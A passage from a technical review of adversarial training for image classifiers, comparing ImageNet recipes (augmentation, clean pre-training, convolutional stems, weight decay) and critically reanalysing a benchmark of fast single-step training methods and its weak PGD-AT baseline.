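On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues got mixed results with a ResNet-18 tested against AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU. SiLU's error on the training images was also 4.1 points higher, so the network had trouble fitting even the data it was trained on. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training settings were the cause, and DeepMind's better-tuned CIFAR-10 baseline did gain from SiLU, though by only about a point. The best amount of curvature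 also differs between the two datasets. Yu and colleagues found that functions sharper than SiLU worked best on CIFAR-10, whereas on ImageNet SiLU beat the sharper Softplus by 3.6 points.

### A light recipe for vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses attention layers to share information among all the patches. In ordinary training, researchers usually combine ViTs with heavy augmentation, such as mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing (overwriting a random rectangle). Debenedetti and colleagues used this recipe to adversarially train XCiT-S12, a ViT variant with 26 million weights. The model reached only 28.70% robust accuracy, compared with 35.51% for another group's ResNet-50 with GELU.

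The search for a better recipe used 100 of the 1,000 classes, a version of the network with 3 million weights, and the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD as the test. It covered all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations. Robust accuracy was 39.22% with no augmentations and 35.38% with all four, and clean accuracy was ten points higher with none. Gradually increasing the perturbation size over the first 20 epochs added 4.4 points. A weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value for these networks, was the best of the seven values tried.

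Debenedetti and colleagues then added the three changes one after another on the full dataset:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Add perturbation warm-up, 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% | 0.66 |
| Replace heavy augmentation with crops, flips and colour changes | 71.70% | 38.78% | 9.42 |
| Raise weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 3.00 |

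Light augmentation accounts for almost three quarters of the gain. Warm-up helped much less on full ImageNet than on the 100-class subset, so an ablation on a subset can show the direction of an effect correctly but not its size.

XCiT also benefits unusually strongly from the light recipe. Switching from the usual recipe to the light one raised the robust accuracy of DeiT-S, a plain ViT, from 32.70% to 37.90%, but that of PoolFormer-M12 only from 34.08% to 34.72%. (PoolFormer's weight decay stayed at the lower value because training collapsed at the higher one.) A ConvNeXt-T failed to train with the usual recipe and reached 44.44% with the light one. In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered the clean accuracy of all four networks by 1 to 2 points, so tuning for clean accuracy there would have led to the wrong settings for robustness, as with weight decay on CIFAR-10.

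Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the light recipe works because it makes the training attack more effective. They compared the loss ℓ after k attack steps with the loss after 200 steps:

$$d_k=\frac{\ell(x+\delta_k)-\ell(x+\delta_{200})}{\ell(x+\delta_{200})}$$

A value near zero means the short attack is almost as strong as the long one. For single-step attacks, the value was much closer to zero for the XCiT trained with light augmentation than for the one trained with heavy augmentation, so the first network had learned from perturbations close to the worst case. This is a correlation, and stronger short attacks might be a result of better training rather than its cause. Training a network with heavy augmentation and more attack steps would test the explanation directly.

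Under the light recipe, training with two steps instead of one did raise the robust accuracy of the largest network, XCiT-L12, from 43.78% to 47.60%. Weak tests can mislead on ImageNet too. The one-step XCiT-L12 scored 0.7 points higher than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10, but 1.4 points lower under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD.

### Starting from an ordinary classifier

Singh and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy with heavy augmentation. They started adversarial training from a network already trained to classify unmodified ImageNet images, a step called clean pre-training.

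They also varied the stem, the part of the network that turns pixels into the first set of vectors. A patch stem converts each patch of the image separately in one step. A convolutional stem applies several small, overlapping filters and shrinks the image gradually. In the smaller networks, this stem increases the number of weights by at most 3.3% and the computation by at most 9%.

Singh and colleagues ran their ablation on a ConvNeXt-T, a ViT-S and an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which processes patches as a ViT does but with convolutions instead of attention. They trained each model with two steps of Auto-PGD and a weight decay of 0.05, chose checkpoints on 4,000 separate images, and tested with AutoAttack. Each table row includes the changes from the rows above it, and each cell gives robust accuracy first with a patch stem, then with a convolutional stem.

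| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1% / 37.6% | 31.7% / 33.5% | 31.8% / 34.4% |
| Add clean pre-training | 41.6% / 42.2% | 38.9% / 41.8% | 39.1% / 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% / 47.5% | 38.5% / 42.1% | 39.2% / 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% / 49.5% | 44.2% / 45.9% | 44.0% / 48.1% |

Clean pre-training raises robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and is the only change that adds more than four points for all six networks. The gain doesn't seem to come from more data, since robust accuracy changed by only −0.4 to +0.2 points when Singh and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

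Part of the gain might come from extra computation. Singh and colleagues count one pass through the network for each attack step and one for each weight update. By this count, their ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem reached 46.5% with 150 passes per image, while the one from Debenedetti and colleagues took 220 passes to reach 44.4%. But the count leaves out pre-training. For the networks with a convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues started from public weights and ran another 100 epochs of ordinary training. Those epochs bring the total to 250 passes, not counting the training that produced the public weights. A fair control would use the same computation for adversarial training from random weights.

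The convolutional stem helps ViTs much more than ConvNeXts. After 300 epochs, it raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points for the ViT-S and 0.9 for the ConvNeXt-T. In larger networks trained for 50 epochs, the gain is 2.6 points for a ViT-B and 0.04 for a ConvNeXt-B. The networks with the new stem also received extra non-adversarial training, but this probably doesn't explain the ViT gain, since their clean accuracy was slightly lower than the others' when adversarial training began.

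The stem matters for ConvNeXt too when the attacks are of a kind not used in training. Changing it raises ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% against attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

Additional attack steps bring small gains on ImageNet. For the ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, going from one step to two adds 1.1 points in a 50-epoch run, and going from two to three adds 0.7 in a 300-epoch run, for a final result of 50.2%. On CIFAR-10, DeepMind's baseline gained 14 points from the second step. A single step may come closer to being enough on ImageNet because the perturbation limit is smaller.

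### Why the studies disagree about heavy augmentation

Both groups report that a ConvNeXt fails to train with heavy augmentation when it starts from random weights. Combined with the other results from Singh and colleagues, this gives all four combinations for the ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem:

| | Crops only | Heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 37.1% | training fails |
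| Clean pre-training | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Heavy augmentation thus helps or hurts depending on the initial weights. Debenedetti and colleagues tested only random initial weights on ImageNet, and their conclusion is correct for that case.

The two groups also mean different things by light augmentation. The baseline of Singh and colleagues uses only crops, while the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues includes flips and colour changes. In a separate test with clean pre-training, Singh and colleagues compared all three levels on networks with convolutional stems:

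| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Crops, flips and colour changes | 45.3% | 43.6% |
| Heavy | 47.5% | 44.0% |

More than half of the ConvNeXt's gain comes from flips and colour changes, which both groups accept. They disagree about the remaining 2.2 points. For the ViT-S, results at the three augmentation levels differ by less than the test's standard error. Since DeiT-S has the same architecture as ViT-S, clean pre-training seems to remove the harm that heavy augmentation did to DeiT-S without producing a benefit, at least within 50 epochs.

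Weight decay may add to the disagreement. Debenedetti and colleagues gained three points by using a weight decay of 0.5 with light augmentation. With heavy augmentation and clean pre-training, the same value lowered the ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5% and the ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%. Heavy augmentation and strong weight decay both make the training images harder to fit, so using them together may be too much. Strong decay could also erase what the network learned in pre-training. At the peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.5 shrinks the weights by about a third per epoch if the gradient doesn't counteract it. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

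The number of attack steps is a less likely cause, because the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% with heavy augmentation and a single attack step. How quickly the learning rate rises at the start of training may matter more. Another group's DeiT-S collapsed under heavy augmentation when the learning rate rose over 5 epochs, but Debenedetti and colleagues trained the same network successfully and credit their use of a 10-epoch rise.

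Singh and colleagues extended training only with heavy augmentation, so it is unclear whether the gain of 2.0 to 5.7 points from longer training depends on that augmentation. The most useful missing experiment is a 300-epoch run with light augmentation and clean pre-training.

### Comparisons of existing networks

Large benchmarks cover more networks than any ablation, but they can't isolate an ingredient. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, built ARES-Bench to test networks on both adversarial examples and natural changes in the images. Singh and colleagues list the ARES-Bench Swin-B, a transformer with 88 million weights, at 56.16% robust accuracy after 300 epochs, and another Swin-B, from the EasyRobust library, at 48.10% after 90 epochs. The two networks have the same design, so the eight-point gap must come from differences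 in training.

With long training, different designs of this size reach similar robust accuracy. The ConvNeXt-B from Liu and colleagues reaches 55.82%, and the best ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues reaches 56.28%. These two networks and the Swin-B are within half a point of each other, which is less than the standard error. Test settings can change robust accuracy by more than that. Singh and colleagues raised a ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 57.3% just by testing it on 256-pixel images, although larger images give the attacker more values to change.

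*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, published in September 2025, compares 36 existing networks with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The networks also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. The attacks include geometric masks, colour shifts and artistic renditions, with no limit on the size of the change, so the results are not comparable with robust accuracy at 4/255.

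When dataset size is the only factor considered, ten times as much training data is associated with a 3.16-point lower attack success rate. But networks trained on more data also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59. When the fitted formula includes network size, the estimated reduction from ten times as much data falls to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many weights. Over the full range of dataset sizes, including network size cuts the estimated benefit of more data from about 13 points to 2.

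Even the smaller estimate combines the effect of dataset size with those of image quality, architecture and training method, which the formula leaves out. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, was the most robust of the 36 networks, slightly ahead of others trained on about 155 times as many images. An ablation would train one architecture with one method on nested subsets of the same images.

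### Which CIFAR-10 findings carried over

Larger networks help on both datasets, and they help more on ImageNet. With convolutional stems and 50 epochs of training, ConvNeXts with 29, 50 and 89 million weights reach 47.5%, 52.4% and 54.4% robust accuracy. Tripling the weights thus adds 6.9 points, whereas DeepMind's CIFAR-10 baseline gained 2.4 points from about seven times the weights. As on CIFAR-10, weight decay can change robust accuracy by many points, and its best value depends on the rest of the recipe. Label smoothing matters little on both datasets. On ImageNet, varying its strength from 0 to 0.2 changed the results of Singh and colleagues by at most 0.2 points.

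Rice and colleagues showed that robust overfitting also occurs on ImageNet, but long training can still help there. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training of a ReLU ResNet-50 to 200 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. In the 2023 ablation, however, all six networks improved when trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation and clean pre-training. On CIFAR-10, longer training helped little without extra data.

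Two CIFAR-10 results look different on ImageNet. Smooth activations gave a small, inconsistent benefit on CIFAR-10 but a large one on ImageNet, although later studies did not test ReLU again because ViTs and ConvNeXts already use GELU. Weight averaging made CutMix useful on CIFAR-10, but Singh and colleagues report that it had little or no effect on robustness on ImageNet, though they give no figures. Xie and colleagues added averaging to their largest network along with AutoAugment, longer training, early stopping and other changes, and gained only 0.6 points from all of them combined.

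None of the three ablation studies compared TRADES with PGD-AT on ImageNet or added generated images to adversarial training there. Generated images gave a large gain on CIFAR-10, but the gain could be much smaller on ImageNet, which already has far more training images.

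## Twenty fast training methods under identical settings

Most fast adversarial training methods use a single attack step, as some of the ImageNet studies did to save computation. In *FastAT Benchmark*, a preprint from April 2026, Pan and Yao trained 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD-AT under identical settings. Their results show how a weak baseline can make the gain from a useful trick look several times larger than it is.

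### A single gradient step

Most fast methods build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

Going from ten attack steps to one cuts PGD-AT from 23 forward passes per image to 5. Pan and Yao measured a smaller proportional drop in training time on a ResNet-18, from 116 minutes for PGD-AT to 33 for plain FGSM training.

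Plain FGSM training often ends in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks, whereas robust overfitting is a gradual decline. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training.

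Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The perturbations from the one-step attack used in training had been similar in direction to those from PGD-10, but the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The one-step attack no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

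Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, start from the finding that one-step perturbations carry information about the correct label, which the network learns to use. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. Pan instead moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed network, which changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. The small change in loss explains why training doesn't undo the collapse, but not why the weights move in that direction.

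The benchmark includes many proposed remedies, among them:

- FGSM-RS, from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, takes its step from a random starting point. They reported that it was as effective as PGD training.
- N-FGSM draws the starting noise from a wider range than the attacker may use.
- FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information saved earlier in training.
- NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured over a whole batch.
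- LIET, the method of Pan, Tang and colleagues, tries to remove the label information from the perturbation.

### The controls and the results

Pan and Yao rewrote every method in one codebase. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it for Tiny ImageNet. They trained each model for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate that rose once and then fell smoothly. They allowed no extra data. For each model, they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset).

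For about half of the methods, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy over three runs with different seeds. The times are for one CIFAR-10 run.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 49 |
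| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 44 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 22.06 ± 0.08% | 11.33 ± 0.06% | 48 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 30 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 32 |
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 32 |
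| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 33 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 49 |

Peak memory on CIFAR-10 is about 1.4 GB for the lightest methods, including LIET, and 2.5 GB for FGSM-PGI. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET peaks at 4.6 GB and FGSM-PGI at 18.6 GB.

### Which rankings survive the noise

If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs each, the difference between their means has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/3). For NuAT and LIET on CIFAR-10, this is 0.14 points, more than the 0.11 points between them. FGSM-PGI is also too close to either to rank reliably. All three beat N-FGSM by more than two points, which is over eight standard errors, so that difference is reliable. PGD-AT with weight averaging leads NuAT by 0.39 points, or nearly three standard errors. This lead is probably real, but PGD-AT with weight averaging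 takes more than twice as long to train.

For some comparisons, the choice of attack matters more than the seed. LIET is 1.8 points ahead of PGD-AT with weight averaging under PGD-50 but 0.5 points behind under AutoAttack.

N-FGSM's mean is 4.7 points higher than FGSM-RS's, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors because the FGSM-RS runs vary so much. The mean is a poor summary of runs that vary this much. The FGSM-RS mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 46% and one at 37%, since the standard deviation is d/√3 when two of three runs score the same and the third scores d points lower.

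The same calculation for ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss around each image, gives two runs at about 47% and one at 3%. Under weaker attacks, it gives the bad run about 47% for PGD-10 and 37% for PGD-50. If this reconstruction is right, the network had masked gradients, and selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy couldn't detect the failure. Pan describes a similar collapsed checkpoint, with 43% accuracy on the held-out images under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

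### Harder datasets

NuAT ranks first among the 19 fast methods on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, although Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calculated from the published means, is 0.56 for all 19 methods and 0.83 without NuAT. GAT also drops far in the rankings, especially on Tiny ImageNet.

LIET's small lead over FGSM-PGI is better supported. It is within the noise on CIFAR-10 but is about three standard errors on CIFAR-100 and four on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET is also 0.11 points ahead of PGD-AT with weight averaging, but that is only one standard error, so the two are best regarded as equal. LIET takes 40% of PGD-AT's training time.

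The benchmark paper's Tiny ImageNet results leave out N-AAER, which reached 47.38% on CIFAR-10. Pan later listed it at 8.74 ± 11.65% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are consistent with one run at 17.0% and one failed run at 0.5%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 200 classes.

### How a weak baseline inflates a trick

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score above plain PGD-AT's 44.33%, but none scores above PGD-AT with weight averaging.

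Averaging appears to add 6.16 points to PGD-AT. DeepMind's ablation on a larger network found a gain of 1.41 points, and there is good reason to think that the 44.33% is too low. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18, PGD-AT and no averaging, and 48.83% when they added label smoothing of 0.4, the strength used in the benchmark. Taking 48.83% as the properly tuned baseline divides the apparent gain into two parts:

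$$\underbrace{50.49-44.33}_{\text{apparent gain: }6.16}=\underbrace{50.49-48.83}_{\text{averaging: }1.66}+\underbrace{48.83-44.33}_{\text{weak baseline: }4.50}$$

This division is an inference, because it combines runs from two laboratories with different schedules. But earlier tests by the benchmark's own laboratory support it. In those tests, averaging raised a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT from 48.68% to 50.26%, a gain of 1.58 points. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain in the benchmark therefore probably comes from the weak baseline. That baseline also makes the fast methods look better, since only seven of the 19 would beat plain PGD-AT if it scored 48.83%.

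The paper is inconsistent about how the two PGD-AT versions differ. It states that every method uses weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.4, yet it lists PGD-AT with weight averaging as a separate baseline. The memory measurements suggest that only plain PGD-AT omits weight averaging, which requires storing a second copy of the weights. Plain PGD-AT uses 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while every other method uses at least 1.39 GB.

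The lack of averaging would explain only about 1.5 percentage points of the gap, and the rest looks like robust overfitting. Plain PGD-AT in the benchmark has 85.35% clean accuracy and 48.35% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 82.52% and 53.58% for Pang and colleagues' network. Higher clean accuracy with much lower robust accuracy is typical of a checkpoint from late in training, although the stated procedure should have selected an earlier one.

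The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. In DeepMind's baseline without averaging, a smooth schedule lowered robust accuracy by over three points, but this loss disappeared in a recipe with averaging. If the same happened here, part of the 6.16 points would come from averaging offsetting the harm done by the schedule, and the figure would overstate what averaging adds to PGD-AT with a suitable schedule.

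Weight averaging also affects the comparison among fast methods, because it can prevent or delay catastrophic overfitting in unstable methods, while stable ones don't need this protection. Pan's later analysis of the benchmark runs thus contradicts Pan and Yao's argument that averaging gives no method an advantage when applied to all of them. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs, the ordinary weights suffered catastrophic overfitting. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of those runs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights. Pan credits averaging with rescuing plain FGSM in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100 the protection was only temporary, since the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could analyse.

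### Identical settings or equal tuning

Identical settings are easy to reproduce, and they prevent a researcher from giving a favoured method a better schedule or a larger network. But a method's results depend partly on how well those settings suit it.

The identical settings may put FGSM-RS at a disadvantage. Pang and colleagues' review of training settings lists 30 epochs for the original FGSM-RS recipe, whereas the benchmark trains for 100, which gives catastrophic overfitting more time to occur. LIET may have an advantage, because the schedule, weight decay and averaging rate match those its developers had already used for it. Pan and Yao are among those developers, and they also co-wrote the paper behind three other methods in the benchmark. None of this suggests that they favoured LIET deliberately, but other methods were trained with settings their developers hadn't chosen.

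The settings also aren't entirely identical. According to Pan and Yao's project page, the program loads one configuration file shared by all methods and another for each method. Some method-specific settings are unavoidable, since NuAT's penalty, for example, needs a weight that PGD-AT doesn't have. Pan and Yao don't explain in the paper how they chose the method-specific values.

The choice can matter a lot for NuAT. In the laboratory's earlier tests, NuAT reached 19.55% on Tiny ImageNet, nearly twice its benchmark score. Pan later combined NuAT's penalty with a second penalty for each individual image in a new method. This method reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 when NuAT's penalty had a weight of 4.0, the value that had worked on CIFAR-10. Lowering that weight to 1.0 raised the score to 26.10%, and adjusting both weights raised it to 27.15%.

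Tuning the two penalty weights moved the new method from half a point behind LIET, which scored 26.64%, to half a point ahead. Pan took LIET's result from the benchmark and didn't tune LIET again, so it isn't clear how much of the lead comes from the new method and how much from the extra tuning.

The alternative is to tune each method separately, trying the same number of settings for each, such as ten. This would be practical on CIFAR-10. One run of all 21 methods takes about 17 hours according to the published times, so ten trials of each would occupy one processor for about a week. On Tiny ImageNet, the same search would take about a month.

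To tune the methods equally, the researcher has to choose among the trials using held-out images, and 1,000 images are too few to tell most settings apart. ELLE's results suggest that PGD-10 would also be too weak an attack for this choice. An equal budget could mean equal trials or equal processor hours. With equal processor hours, LIET would get 2.7 trials for every trial of PGD-AT with weight averaging.

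Pang and colleagues recommend using consistent settings and retraining older methods with well-tuned settings. These recommendations conflict when methods need different settings. Equal tuning is the better standard for finding out what caused a gain, because it lets the baseline improve too. A benchmark with identical settings can approximate equal tuning by tuning the baseline thoroughly and checking it against the best published result for the same network. In this benchmark, that check would have shown that plain PGD-AT was more than four points below the best published result.
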